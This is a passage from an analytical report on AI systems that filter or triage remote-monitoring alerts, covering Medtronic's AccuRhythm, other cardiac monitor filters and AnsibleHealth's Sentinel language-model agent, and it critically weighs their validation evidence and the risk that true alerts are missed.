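The Boston figures have limits, but they are measurements, whereas companies often announce projections in similar terms. In January 2026 AMC Health (2026), an American company that monitors people with long-term conditions, announced an "AI-driven" system for alerts about weight, blood pressure and pulse. Its data scientists had searched insurance claims and more than 15 million readings, collected over six years, for patterns over several days that preceded hospital visits or death. The new system uses percentage change in weight, for example, where the old one used a fixed number of pounds. It also treats an increase in how often a patient takes measurements as a possible sign of trouble.

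AMC Health reports that only 24% of red alerts under the old thresholds were associated with evidence of deterioration. It projects that the new system will cut the volume of alerts by 45% and improve positive predictive value by "nearly 20%", while preserving patients' outcomes. The new system could still lose useful alerts, depending on what "nearly 20%" means. If the cut applies equally to red alerts, 55 of every 100 would remain. If the improvement is relative, positive predictive value would rise from 24% to about 29%, and only about 16 of those 55 alerts would be linked to deterioration, a third fewer than the original 24.

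If the company means 20 percentage points, the value rises to about 44%, which almost exactly matches keeping all 24 useful alerts in a total of 55 (43.6%). Under this reading, the company projects that the system will remove 45 alerts without losing any useful ones. AMC Health does not say in the announcement whether it found this in its stored data or assumed it. In Boston, the machine-learning system sent 40% fewer useful alerts than the thresholds did. AMC Health's system may not lose the same share, because its patients and readings are different, but the company would need evidence to show that it loses none.

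The company also reports that its programmes reduced hospital admissions by an average of 23% compared with controls, whom it doesn't describe. Those programmes used the old alerts, so the figure is not evidence about the new ones. AMC Health said it would compare the new system with control groups, measuring workload, emergency visits, admissions and deaths as well as positive predictive value. It does not appear to have published results. Admissions and deaths will matter most, because positive predictive value doesn't count patients who deteriorate without an alert.

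## Implanted heart monitors: an AI that hides false alerts

The researchers in Copenhagen and Boston compared their systems on stored recordings, so no patient's care depended on what a new filter withheld. But filtering is already part of routine care for heart monitors implanted under the skin. Since 2022 the device maker Medtronic has run software called AccuRhythm, which re-examines what these monitors detect and hides whatever it classifies as false. Several groups have counted how many alerts this removes, but they have learned far less about whether it also hides alerts that clinicians needed to see.

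### What the monitor records

An insertable cardiac monitor is about a third of the size of an AAA battery and works for up to three years, or longer in some recent models. A typical patient has had an unexplained faint or stroke and may have an abnormal heart rhythm too rare for a short test to catch. Two electrodes on the device pick up the heart's electrical signal, which doctors read as a trace called an electrocardiogram (ECG). One Medtronic monitor, the Reveal LINQ, starts a recording when it detects atrial fibrillation or related fast rhythms, slow rhythms, pauses, or fast rhythms from the lower chambers of the heart (FDA, 2023). Patients can also start a recording when they feel ill.

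The monitor sends each recording, which clinicians call an episode, to the manufacturer's server, where clinic staff review it. One alert can cover several episodes.

Many episodes are false because the monitors rely on the timing of heartbeats. Atrial fibrillation makes the gaps between beats irregular, but so do early extra beats, which are often harmless. Kamsani, Middeldorp and colleagues' *Accuracy of implantable loop recorders* compared monitors from four manufacturers and attributed about three-quarters of the false alerts for atrial fibrillation to extra beats, according to HCPLive's *FDA-Cleared, AI-Assisted ECG Analyzer Algorithm Reduces False Positives in ICMs* (2026). False pauses often occur because the signal from a heartbeat is too weak for the device to detect, so the device records a gap although the heart never stopped.

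### How AccuRhythm decides what to hide

*Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the filter works. When an episode of atrial fibrillation or a pause reaches Medtronic's server, a convolutional neural network, a type of network that learns to recognise shapes in a signal, analyses the ECG. Medtronic trained it on a million expert-labelled ECGs. The network classifies each episode as either false or "true/indeterminate". The system hides the episodes classified as false from the clinician and still shows the rest, including doubtful ones. The network doesn't analyse episodes of slow rhythm, or of fast rhythm from the lower chambers of the heart.

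Clinicians always see episodes linked to symptoms, atrial fibrillation that lasts more than an hour, infrequent pauses, and pauses recorded under certain device settings, because these bypass the filter. If a patient faints and marks the event on her phone, the clinic will see any pause the monitor recorded, even if the network would have classified it as false. But if she has 20 minutes of atrial fibrillation in her sleep and notices nothing, the clinic will see the episode only if the network classifies it as real. If she has had an unexplained stroke, that episode could be the finding her doctors were looking for.

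Medtronic warns in its safety information, *LINQ II ICM ISW*, that the software may classify a true episode as false and suppress it.

### The validation figures

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of two validation tests on independent sets of episodes. In one test, on 1,856 episodes of atrial fibrillation from 955 patients, the network removed 88.2% of the false alerts and kept 99.2% of the true ones. In the other, on 2,766 pauses from 382 patients, it removed 97.4% of the false alerts and kept all the true ones.

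Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 atrial fibrillation episodes, half of them true. Based on the figures for atrial fibrillation, AccuRhythm would hide 441 of the 500 false episodes and 4 of the 500 true ones. That would leave 555 episodes to review, 89% of them true. About one in 111 of the 445 hidden episodes would be true, so a clinician who checked a few dozen of them would probably find no mistakes.

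These percentages measure only how the filter handled episodes the monitor had already detected, so an arrhythmia that the monitor failed to detect doesn't count as a miss. They also count episodes rather than patients. Hiding one episode matters little for someone who has atrial fibrillation every day, but a patient whose only episode is hidden may go undiagnosed.

Much of the published evidence for the figures comes from Medtronic. When it launched the software, Medtronic (2022) reported that the filter removed 74.1% of false alerts for atrial fibrillation and kept 99.3% of true ones. A later company announcement reports further improvement, citing an April 2023 white paper that Medtronic holds as "data on file". The FDA had cleared the software in June 2021, under the name Zelda, after bench testing. The clearance summary in Innolitics' *LINQ II Insertable Cardiac Monitor, Zelda AI ECG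 Classification System* (2021) states that all results met Medtronic's criteria but gives neither the results nor the criteria.

The clearance also includes a plan that lets Medtronic retrain the network or move its threshold if tests show that sensitivity or specificity improves and no other measure gets worse. The network does not learn while in use, but its performance can change from one release to the next. Katapadi and colleagues used data from July 2022 to April 2024, so their results may combine more than one version.

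### Labelling episodes, and filters from other companies

Biotronik, another manufacturer, took a different approach with its SmartECG software, which labels the episodes it classifies as false but leaves them in view.

In *Implantable cardiac monitors*, Bisignani et al. (2024) measured how often SmartECG rejected true arrhythmias. A board of three clinicians confirmed 708 episodes as true arrhythmias, and SmartECG had rejected 15 of them (2.1%). It rejected 5 of the 114 true episodes of atrial fibrillation (4.4%) and none of the 85 true pauses. Given these sample sizes, the actual error rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 10% for atrial fibrillation and as high as 4% for pauses.

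The researchers also checked whether the 15 affected patients would have gone undiagnosed. For 12 of them, SmartECG had accepted another episode of the same arrhythmia, earlier or within three days. Bisignani et al. conclude that the risk of missing a relevant arrhythmia is limited. This patient-level check is more informative than the error rate alone, and a similar check of AccuRhythm's hidden episodes would be useful.

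However, Reddy, Danford and Kutty (2025) argue in *Silencing the Monitor That Cried Wolf*, a letter about the study by Katapadi and colleagues, that flagging non-actionable alerts and still showing them to clinicians would sacrifice most of the time savings. That depends on how long labelled episodes take to review. Labelling would keep most of the savings if a clinician can confirm a label in 20 seconds, but almost none if a labelled episode takes as long as any other. Staff who stopped opening labelled episodes would save the time but would no longer catch alerts that the AI had labelled wrongly.

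Newer filters also hide episodes, as AccuRhythm does. Abbott added two networks, CARE-AF and CARE-Pause, to the system for its Assert-IQ monitor, and the FDA cleared them in September 2025. The clearance summary in Innolitics' *Assert-IQ (DM5000)* (2025) gives detailed results, unlike the one for AccuRhythm. Abbott used at most two episodes from each patient, so a few people with many similar episodes could not dominate the results.

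The French company Implicity sells software that works with monitors from all the main manufacturers. In July 2026, the FDA cleared its latest version to filter alerts that have already passed the manufacturer's own filter. *Implicity ILR ECG Analyzer Receives FDA Clearance* (Hodson, 2026) reports that, in published research, the algorithm cut false episodes by up to 76%. That figure matches the result in *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm* (Crespin, Rosier and colleagues, 2023). Rosier is Implicity's chief executive, and the study predates the version cleared in 2026.

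| Software | Type of episode | True episodes kept | False episodes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AccuRhythm (Medtronic) | Atrial fibrillation | 99.2% | 88.2% |
| AccuRhythm (Medtronic) | Pauses | 100% | 97.4% |
| CARE-AF (Abbott) | Atrial fibrillation | 97.3% | 81.0% |
| CARE-Pause (Abbott) | Pauses | 99.2% | 90.6% |
| Implicity, 2023 study | All types | 98.6% | 76.0% |

The companies used different patients and episodes, so the table cannot rank the products. It does show what might happen if a clinic used two filters in a row. If AccuRhythm keeps 99.2% of true episodes of atrial fibrillation, and Implicity's software keeps 98.6% of those, the clinic would see 97.8%. It would lose 22 true episodes in every 1,000, instead of 8 with AccuRhythm alone. The loss would be smaller if both filters tended to reject the same true episodes. Katapadi and colleagues warn that too many layers may reduce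 sensitivity.

### 140 American clinics

To estimate how much work AccuRhythm saves, Katapadi and colleagues obtained records from Octagos Health, which reviews transmissions for 140 clinics in the United States. Of the 19,320 patients, 6,109 had a LINQ II, Medtronic's newer monitor, with AccuRhythm. The other 13,211 had older Medtronic devices or monitors from Abbott, Biotronik or Boston Scientific.

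Octagos staff dismiss some transmissions and forward the rest to the clinic. The researchers counted the dismissed ones, which they call non-actionable alerts. For every 600 patients, the LINQ II produced 2,110 of these alerts a year, 58.5% fewer than the 5,078 from the other monitors. The researchers multiplied the difference of 2,968 alerts by an earlier study's estimate of 11.3 minutes of staff time per alert. They projected that a clinic with 600 patients would save 559 hours and $29,470 a year with the LINQ II.

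The study counted dismissed alerts, but it doesn't establish that AccuRhythm caused the difference between the two groups. The groups had different devices, and perhaps different illnesses. The statistical models didn't adjust for age, reason for monitoring, or time since the implant. The reason for monitoring could matter a great deal, because "non-actionable" alerts include true episodes of an arrhythmia the clinic already knows about. A patient with known atrial fibrillation may send many of these, while a patient who has fainted once may send none.

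Results for the individual manufacturers suggest that such differences were large. Boston Scientific's monitors produced 7,907 dismissed alerts per 600 patients, whereas the other three comparison groups had between 4,232 and 4,481. Without the Boston Scientific patients, the reduction would be about 51% instead of 58.5%, and the projected saving about 420 hours instead of 559. Yet when Kamsani and colleagues compared ECGs from four monitors, Boston Scientific's had the highest positive predictive value for atrial fibrillation, 0.73, compared with 0.56 for the LINQ II. A device can evidently have a relatively high share of true alerts in one dataset and the most dismissed alerts in another, so the number of dismissed alerts is a poor measure of how many were false.

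Comparing Medtronic's own monitors is fairer because it removes differences between manufacturers, though the patients and their devices' settings may still have differed. Patients with older models had 4,295 dismissed alerts a year per 600 patients, about twice as many as those with the LINQ II.

The projected hours are less certain than the alert counts. Nobody timed staff at the 140 clinics, and those staff did not review these alerts because Octagos had already dismissed them. The 559 hours therefore apply to a hypothetical clinic that reviews all its own alerts. Antoun and colleagues still list the figure among the "tangible benefits" of early use, writing that clinics "saved an estimated 559 personnel hours".

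Two authors were employees and shareholders of Medtronic, which also paid the journal's open-access fee, and two others held shares in Octagos. These interests are a reason to look at what the paper leaves out, though they don't make the counts wrong. The paper does not report how many alerts Octagos forwarded to clinicians for each group. If patients with the LINQ II also had far fewer actionable alerts than similar patients with other monitors, that could mean the filter was hiding true episodes.

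### Four Scottish hospitals

Alexander and colleagues followed the same 445 patients before and after four Scottish hospitals switched on AccuRhythm. They planned to compare the 12 months before activation with the 12 months after. All but seven patients had the older Reveal LINQ monitor, which can also use the software, and 440 had a monitor because of fainting.

Clinicians viewed 4,261 alerts in the first period and 2,509 in the second, a fall of 1,752, or 41%. But according to its records, the software hid only 1,007 alerts. Without it, clinicians would have viewed 3,516 alerts in the second period (2,509 + 1,007), still 745 fewer than in the first. Something other than the software therefore accounts for 43% of the fall.

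AccuRhythm's filter removed 1,007 of 3,516 potential alerts, or 29%, which is the better measure of its effect. In their abstract, Alexander and colleagues give 29% as the size of the fall from 4,261 alerts to 2,509, but that fall is 41%. Their test of statistical significance also applies to the whole fall, which averaged 3.9 alerts per patient, including the 2.3 removed by the AI.

The dates in the paper may explain the missing 745 alerts. Alexander and colleagues give 25 May 2025 as the activation date, so 12 months of follow-up would have ended in late May 2026, about a month after the journal published the paper on 22 April 2026. Either the activation date is wrong or the follow-up was shorter than 12 months.

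At the first period's rate of 355 alerts a month, it would take 9.9 months to reach 3,516 alerts. If the second period ended in late March 2026, its shorter length could explain the entire fall of 745, although that would have left only a month for analysis, review and publication. If it ended earlier, the monthly number of potential alerts must have risen. The 29% figure is more reliable because both of its numbers come from the second period.

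The results also varied widely between the hospitals. In the table, "potential alerts" are those that clinicians viewed plus those that the AI hid.

| Hospital | Patients | Viewed before activation | Potential alerts afterwards | Hidden by the AI | Viewed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 2,360 | 1,802 | 599 (33%) | 1,203 |
| 2 | 242 | 1,716 | 1,439 | 339 (24%) | 1,100 |
| 3 | 56 | 112 | 178 | 31 (17%) | 147 |
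| 4 | 54 | 73 | 97 | 38 (39%) | 59 |
| All | 445 | 4,261 | 3,516 | 1,007 (29%) | 2,509 |

At hospital 3, clinicians viewed more alerts after activation than before, even though the AI hid 31. Potential alerts rose at hospitals 3 and 4 and fell at the other two, so a shorter second period cannot fully explain the changes. No single hospital's change was statistically significant.

A few patients could produce swings like these, because 7% of patients, about 31 people, sent more than 90% of the alerts. If that share held in the first period, those 31 sent more than 120 alerts each on average, while the other 414 sent about one each. Changing the settings on six of the monitors that sent the most alerts could have removed some 740 alerts without any AI. The Rotterdam clinic also found that a small share of patients sent a large share of the alerts, and it was able to change something for about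 half of those patients. Alexander and colleagues suggest checking patients who send many alerts for weak signals, unsuitable settings and overuse of the symptom button.

Poor connections may also have affected the totals. During the study, 104 of the 445 patients lost contact with the monitoring service at times. Alerts that arrive late or never arrive lower the clinic's count without making patients safer.

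Like Katapadi and colleagues, the Scottish researchers estimated the time saved instead of measuring it. They multiplied the 1,007 hidden alerts by 11 to 13 minutes each, which is more cautious than using the full fall of 1,752 alerts. This gave 185 to 218 hours a year, or about four hours a week across the four hospitals. At 11.3 minutes per alert, the saving would be about 256 hours for 600 patients, less than half the American projection. The gap may reflect different patients as well as different methods. If the second period was shorter than 12 months, the true annual saving would be somewhat larger.

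### Why routine use falls short of the validation

The validation results of 88.2% and 97.4% are shares of false alerts, whereas the Scottish figure of 29% is a share of all alerts, including true ones and those that bypass the filter. The lower Scottish figure therefore doesn't show that the filter performed worse. If only 29% of all alerts were false, a perfect filter would remove only 29% of all alerts.

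Cocchiara, Brescia and colleagues (2025) report in *Optimising implantable loop recorder alerts with artificial intelligence* that AccuRhythm removed 62% of false pause alerts and 33% of false atrial fibrillation alerts among 800 patients with Medtronic monitors. Both figures are well below the validation results, and the atrial fibrillation figure is less than half of what validation found.

Weak signals may explain part of the shortfall. Each heartbeat produces a tall spike on the ECG called the R wave. All the false alerts that remained after filtering came from patients whose R wave measured less than 0.4 millivolts. Spikes that small give both the monitor and the network less signal to analyze. Better placement of the device could therefore prevent some false alerts that software does not remove.

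Cocchiara and colleagues report a saving of 210 hours over six months, or about 315 hours a year per 600 patients. That is closer to the Scottish estimate than to the American one. But they also report a saving of 1,128 hours for a subset of 465 patients, based on a comparison before and after activation, and they do not reconcile the two figures in their abstract.

A reduction in episodes can overstate how much work the software saves clinicians. Middeldorp, Thomas and colleagues (2025) studied the LINQ II at 26 American centres in *Use of artificial intelligence algorithms to reduce transmissions in implantable loop recorders*. AccuRhythm reduced episodes by 40% but alerts by only 20%, according to *New Study in Heart Rhythm Highlights Significant Reductions in Alert Burden*, a press release from PaceMate, the company that supplied the data. This difference would be expected if many alerts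 contain several episodes, because a clinician still has to open an alert when the software hides two false episodes out of three.

Kamsani and colleagues checked 25,826 alerts that had reached the review stage from four brands of monitor, using a random sample of 1,140 patients at 25 centres. Of the LINQ II's atrial fibrillation alerts, 56% were true. If all those alerts had passed through a filter as good as the one in the validation test, only about 13% of the original episodes could have been true. False alerts may be that common before filtering, the filter may perform worse in practice, or some of the alerts may never have gone through it. HCPLive does not report how many did. Whatever the reason, clinicians cannot assume that an alert is true just because the device has AI.

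### The search for missed rhythms

None of these reports on AccuRhythm in routine use includes a count of the true episodes it hid. Cocchiara and colleagues write that the software preserved diagnostic accuracy, but their abstract contains no figure for missed episodes. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess patient outcomes. Their table lists the 1,007 hidden alerts as 887 "false AF" and 120 "false pause", but these are the network's own classifications, and the paper describes no expert check of them. Experts can check them only if the hidden episodes remain retrievable, and one way to do so is to review dismissed alerts at random.

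Checking the hidden episodes would still miss arrhythmias that the monitor itself failed to detect. Finding those requires a second recording, such as one from a Holter monitor, a portable device with electrodes on the chest that records every heartbeat for several days. *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor* compared Abbott's system with Holter recordings from 135 patients, 39 of whom had atrial fibrillation on the Holter. The implanted monitor detected the condition in all 39. The AI then removed 72.6% of the false episodes and none of the true ones.

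This is stronger evidence than a validation test on episodes alone, but all the patients were already known to have atrial fibrillation, which caused symptoms and had not responded to drugs. In Abbott's *Post-Market Study Evaluating Assert-IQ ICM Performance Confirms Gold Standard Level AF Detection* (2026), the 39 patients had 1,004 true episodes, an average of about 26 each. Even if the AI had hidden several, clinicians would still have seen others from almost every patient. The result is therefore weak evidence about a person who has one short episode in a year. In Abbott's larger test on 911 patients, the same type of network removed 2.7% of true episodes.

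Another way to look for misses is to search MAUDE, the FDA's public database of reports on faulty devices. According to KFF Health News, hospitals and doctors report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the manufacturer, which must investigate and report cases to the FDA. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes reports on dozens of AI-enhanced products, including a heart monitor that had allegedly overlooked abnormal heartbeats.

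At least 16 of the reports alleged that Medtronic's AI-assisted monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, according to iTiger's *AI Integration in Hospitals Brings Risks of Surgical Errors and Misidentified Organs*, which relays the Reuters findings. None of the 16 mentioned an injury, according to Patsnap Synapse's summary of the investigation. Medtronic gave the FDA its explanation for some of the incidents.

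These reports do not establish that AccuRhythm hid any true episodes. Reuters notes that FDA device reports may be incomplete and are not meant to determine an incident's cause. A rhythm could have been missed because the monitor never detected it, the device's settings excluded it, the transmission failed, or the filter removed it. Nobody can calculate a miss rate from the 16 reports either, without knowing how many patients had these monitors and how many true episodes they had.

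The small number is not reassuring either. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes research on medical devices in general that found an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events, after the FDA allowed some companies to submit late and incomplete information. True alerts hidden by a filter are especially likely to go unreported, because the clinic learns of one only if the patient faints again, has a stroke, or happens to have another ECG at the right moment, and someone then checks what the monitor had recorded.

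## Sentinel: a language-model agent that reads the chart before rating a reading

AccuRhythm analyses a heart tracing without any other information about the patient, but the urgency of a reading often depends on the medical record. An oxygen level of 88% may be normal for someone with COPD and dangerous for someone who left hospital yesterday after pneumonia. Nurses check the record after an alert arrives. AnsibleHealth, an American company that cares for people with several long-term illnesses, built Sentinel to check it before rating a reading. The company described its tests of the system in a preprint in March 2026.

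### From a reading to a rating

Sentinel is an agent, a language model that can call other software, process the results and choose what to call next. It uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and has 21 tools for searching patients' records and medical terminology. The records come from health information exchanges, the networks American hospitals and clinics use to share data.

For every reading in the main test, the agent retrieved the patient's basic details, conditions, medicines, past contacts with care and earlier readings. It also opened clinical notes for 54% of readings and summaries from the exchanges for 29%. It made an average of 14.2 searches for readings it rated as emergencies and 8.7 for those it rated harmless.

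The agent then assigns one of four levels and writes an explanation that cites the data. "Emergency" calls for a response within 60 minutes, and "urgent" for action the same day. "Monitor" means someone should review the reading, though not that day, and "not an issue" requires no response. AnsibleHealth counts the first two levels as actionable. The agent is instructed to choose "emergency" if it thinks a patient might be in immediate danger.

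In one of the company's examples, an 87-year-old woman taking a diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid, had a weight reading of 72.05 kg, which means little on its own. The agent found that her earlier weights had been between 66.75 and 68.8 kg, that she had left hospital the day before, and that her oxygen was 90%, below her usual 92–96%. Her record also listed swollen limbs and breathlessness when lying flat. Together, these findings suggested that fluid was building up quickly. The agent considered "emergency" but chose "urgent" because she was exercising with a stable pulse and blood pressure and her weight had risen over days. It made 12 tool calls and took 85 seconds.

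Most of the clinicians who rated the same reading chose "not an issue". Of the two physicians who later reviewed the case, one chose "urgent" and the other "emergency".

The example is less convincing as evidence that the task needs a language model. AnsibleHealth's own simple rules included an alert for any gain of more than 2 kg in two days, and this patient had gained at least 3 kg. In the company's other example of a justified escalation, the patient's blood pressure was 172/117, which the Rotterdam clinic's ordinary diastolic limit of 105 would also have caught. The agent corrected the clinicians in both cases, but a threshold would have too. Unlike a threshold, the agent also explains its rating, which could save a nurse from searching the chart.

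### Fewer false alerts than thresholds, and more misses

For the main test, AnsibleHealth took 500 stored readings from 340 patients in 25 US states. Three doctors and three nurse practitioners (nurses qualified to diagnose and prescribe) rated the readings on the same four levels, and each reading was rated by three of the six. They saw 30 days of charts, the patient's conditions and hospital stays, a year of clinical notes and summaries of recent calls, but not each other's ratings or the agent's.

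The reviewers' majority vote was the reference standard. The researchers excluded 33 readings on which the three reviewers chose three different levels. The majority rated 104 of the remaining 467 as actionable. The researchers ran two simpler systems on the same readings. One used fixed thresholds, and the other, the adaptive baseline, used limits based on each patient's own history.

| System | Actionable readings flagged | Actionable readings missed | False positives | Positive predictive value |
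|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 102 | 2 | 148 | 40.8% |
| Sentinel | 92 | 12 | 52 | 63.9% |
| Adaptive baseline | 19 | 85 | 22 | 46.3% |

Replacing the fixed thresholds with Sentinel would remove 96 false positives and add 10 misses, or about 10 fewer false positives for each added miss. In the Boston comparison, the ratio for moving from thresholds to machine learning was about 25 to 1, but a useful alert there was one that matched a change in care, so the two ratios measure different things.

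Sentinel's extra misses matter less if someone eventually sees the readings. The published totals imply that Sentinel rated 10 of its 12 misses as "monitor" and the other two as "not an issue". A clinician would still review the "monitor" readings on a later day. The thresholds rated both of their misses as "monitor".

AnsibleHealth's thresholds were also strict, which made it easier for Sentinel to produce fewer false positives. The software gave an "urgent" rating for a single systolic reading above 140 mmHg, whereas the Rotterdam clinic set its limit at 170. It did the same for a fall of 20 mmHg since the last reading, or for a weight gain of more than 1 kg in a day, even in a patient without heart failure. It applied all these rules together and kept the most severe result. Looser limits would have produced fewer false positives and probably more misses, and might have come closer to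 Sentinel's results at almost no cost.

The positive predictive value of 63.9% would probably be lower in ordinary use. Sentinel rated a third of the 500 readings as actionable, but only about a tenth of its ratings in a separate test on 100 readings were actionable, so the 500 seem to include an unusually large share of abnormal readings. If a clinic received 1,000 readings a day and 50 needed action, Sentinel would flag 44 of the 50 and 136 others at the same sensitivity and specificity, for a positive predictive value of about 25%. The thresholds would flag 49 of the 50 and 387 others, for about 11%. Clinicians would have 180 alerts to review instead of 436, but about three-quarters of the 180 would be false. Sentinel's specificity might be higher when most readings are normal.

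### How a patient's average can hide illness

The adaptive baseline caught only 19 of the 104 actionable readings and rated 11 of the 24 emergencies "not an issue". Its main rule compared each reading with the patient's average over the previous 30 days, using standard deviations to account for how much that patient's readings usually varied. A reading more than two standard deviations from the average was rated "monitor", more than three "urgent" and more than four "emergency".

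If a patient's systolic pressure has averaged 175 mmHg for a month with a standard deviation of 10, the rule treats a reading of 190 as normal because it is only 1.5 standard deviations above the average. A reading would have to exceed 205 to count as urgent. With a standard deviation of 15, the urgent limit rises to 220. The rule therefore sets the highest limits for patients who are both chronically ill and unstable.

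Two other rules checked for sudden changes and for several unusual readings in a row, but they too compared readings with the patient's own recent variation. A reading automatically received "not an issue" if the patient had fewer than ten earlier readings, which removes protection in the first days of monitoring.

These results don't rule out personal limits in general. In the Amsterdam simulation, personal limits found more events but sent far more false alerts, because the researchers set them much closer to the patient's usual readings. AnsibleHealth's version found fewer events and sent fewer false alerts. A clinic could combine a personal limit with a fixed ceiling, so that a pressure of 190 would trigger an alert even if it had become usual for that patient. The two baselines are extremes, and Sentinel's results fall between them, which doesn't show that Sentinel would do better than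 a simple combination.

### Results at each level

The next table, worked out from the published totals, shows how Sentinel rated the readings at each level.

| Majority of clinicians | Sentinel: emergency | Sentinel: urgent | Sentinel: monitor | Sentinel: not an issue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 23 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Urgent | 23 | 45 | 10 | 2 | 80 |
| Monitor | 8 | 35 | 53 | 25 | 121 |
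| Not an issue | 2 | 7 | 30 | 203 | 242 |
| Total | 56 | 88 | 93 | 230 | 467 |

Sentinel identified 23 of the 24 emergencies and rated the other one urgent. It rated 45 of the 80 urgent readings correctly and most of the other 35 as emergencies. The instruction to choose "emergency" when in doubt may explain many of these overestimates.

Only 23 of Sentinel's 56 emergency ratings matched the rating given by the majority of clinicians. The majority wanted another 23 of those readings dealt with the same day, so a nurse who treated them as emergencies would have acted sooner than necessary but not wasted the effort. The majority thought the other ten could wait or be ignored. A team that promised to respond to emergency ratings within an hour would still have to do so more than twice for each emergency the clinicians recognised.

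Sentinel has a clear advantage here over the thresholds, which never rated any reading an emergency. A nurse using the thresholds would have to look for 24 emergencies among 250 readings all marked "urgent", whereas Sentinel would put 23 of them in a group of 56 at the top of the list. For a clinic that wants to rank alerts without hiding any, this is probably the most useful result in the preprint.

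Sentinel matched the majority's exact level on 69.4% of all readings, compared with 53.5% for the thresholds and 50.1% for the adaptive baseline. Exact matches are a poor measure of performance, though, because a system that rated every reading "not an issue" would have scored 51.8% while missing every emergency.

### Six clinicians who often disagreed

The clinicians whose ratings formed the reference standard often disagreed. On average, two clinicians rating the same reading chose the same level 59.7% of the time. All three reviewers agreed on only 214 of the 500 readings. One clinician rated 0.8% of readings as emergencies and another rated 16%, so whether a reading counted as an emergency depended partly on who reviewed it.

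The clinicians were also inconsistent in their own ratings. Each rated 20 of the readings repeatedly, and on average they were consistent on 76% of them, with a range from 55% to 95%. Sentinel gave the same rating in all five runs for 83 of 100 readings. The researchers write that this was better than most of the reviewers, but three of the six did better than 83%. For the 17 readings whose ratings varied, a patient's place in the queue could depend on which run the clinic used. Agreement between runs was weakest for "urgent" ratings.

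Because the reference standard is a majority rating, a disagreement could be the agent's mistake or the majority's. Sentinel matched individual clinicians 62.1% of the time, slightly more often than they matched each other. It therefore behaved much like a seventh reviewer from the same group, and agreement alone can't show that it was better than the other six.

If a reading counts as actionable when at least one of its three reviewers called it urgent or an emergency, Sentinel's sensitivity falls from 88.5% to 80.0% and its specificity rises from 85.7% to 92.0%. By this standard, the agent missed 35 of 175 actionable readings, but only 26 of its 166 alerts had no support from any reviewer.

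### Did the agent beat every clinician?

AnsibleHealth claims that Sentinel was more sensitive than any of the six clinicians. The researchers tested this with a leave-one-out comparison, which scores each clinician against a standard that excludes their own vote. Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe rate a reading. To score Anna, the researchers look only at Ben's and Chloe's ratings. If both chose "emergency" and Anna chose "urgent", she has missed an emergency. If Ben and Chloe disagree, the reading doesn't count for Anna. The researchers scored the agent against the same pairs of clinicians.

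In these comparisons, Sentinel identified 39 of 40 emergencies (97.5%), while the clinicians together identified 24 of 40 (60%). The method is fair in principle, but the 40 comparisons come from the same 24 emergencies as before, 8 of them unanimous and 16 split. A reading that all three reviewers rated an emergency counts three times, once for each reviewer left out. A reading that only two rated an emergency counts once, for the reviewer who disagreed. Sentinel's 39 out of 40 is therefore the earlier 23 out of 24 counted in another way. With only 24 cases, treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 79% to nearly 100%.

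One nurse practitioner accounts for almost half of the gap between Sentinel and the clinicians. This reviewer gave the top rating to only one of eight emergencies, but rated 20 of 21 actionable readings as either urgent or an emergency. The reviewer must therefore have rated at least six of the seven "missed" emergencies as urgent, which would still have led to action the same day. Sentinel identified only one or two more emergencies than each of the other five clinicians.

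Sentinel flagged 19 of those 21 actionable readings, and the same nurse practitioner flagged 20. This also contradicts the researchers' broader conclusion that the agent was "outperforming every individual clinician on both metrics", although they note the result themselves.

The evidence better supports the more modest claim that, in this exercise, Sentinel missed considerably less than a typical reviewer and overtriaged only slightly more. Across all the leave-one-out comparisons, it rated readings too low in 5.6% of cases, compared with 12.0% for the clinicians, and too high in 18.9%, compared with 16.3%. It flagged 91% of actionable readings, and the clinicians flagged 69%.

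The result may not fully carry over to a clinic, because the reviewers probably didn't work as they would on duty. They had unlimited time, but their median time per reading was between 7 and 28 seconds. They judged isolated readings from a prepared summary, while the agent spent a median of 94.5 seconds retrieving and combining data. The researchers acknowledge that this difference may account for part of the gap. A nurse on duty can also call the patient to ask about symptoms, which neither the reviewers nor the agent could do.

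### Checking one kind of error

Sentinel rated 105 of the 467 readings higher than the majority did and 38 lower. AnsibleHealth asked two physicians to review 17 readings that Sentinel had rated at least two levels higher, to find out whether the agent or the majority was right.

The physicians jointly judged the agent's level justified in 11 of the 17 cases. In the other six, they chose a level higher than the clinician majority's but lower than the agent's. The researchers combine the two groups and report that the review validated 100% of the escalations. Before discussing the cases, one physician had fully supported the agent in 7 and the other in 11.

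The physicians saw the agent's full explanation before giving their own ratings. A well-written argument for urgency can persuade a reader, and clinicians' reliance on AI advice is a known problem. The physicians also knew how the original reviewers had voted. A stricter test would have shown them only the patient's data and mixed these 17 readings with others on which the agent and the clinicians had agreed.

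More importantly, the physicians reviewed only readings that Sentinel rated higher than the majority did, so their review could only improve the agent's record. They reviewed none of the 38 readings it rated lower, including the two urgent readings it rated "not an issue". Those are the errors most likely to harm someone if a clinic lets the agent hide alerts.

The researchers had two language models, including the one that had made the ratings (Claude Opus 4.6), group the agent's reasons for all 105 cases of overtriage. The largest groups were big swings in blood pressure (25 cases), trends that had worsened over several days (20) and low oxygen in a patient already receiving extra oxygen (15). In about 15 others, the agent had escalated because nobody had contacted a patient with complex illness for weeks, which is a good reason to call but seldom requires a call the same day. Sentinel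 also sometimes gave a normal blood pressure, such as 121/75, too urgent a rating because the patient's earlier readings had varied widely.

The researchers defend this overtriage by arguing that a missed emergency can't be undone, while an unnecessary alert can be managed. The argument is fair when Sentinel is compared with the six reviewers, who missed more. But most clinics would install Sentinel in place of thresholds, and they would then miss more, since the thresholds missed 2 actionable readings and Sentinel missed 12.

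### Stored readings and a company's own study

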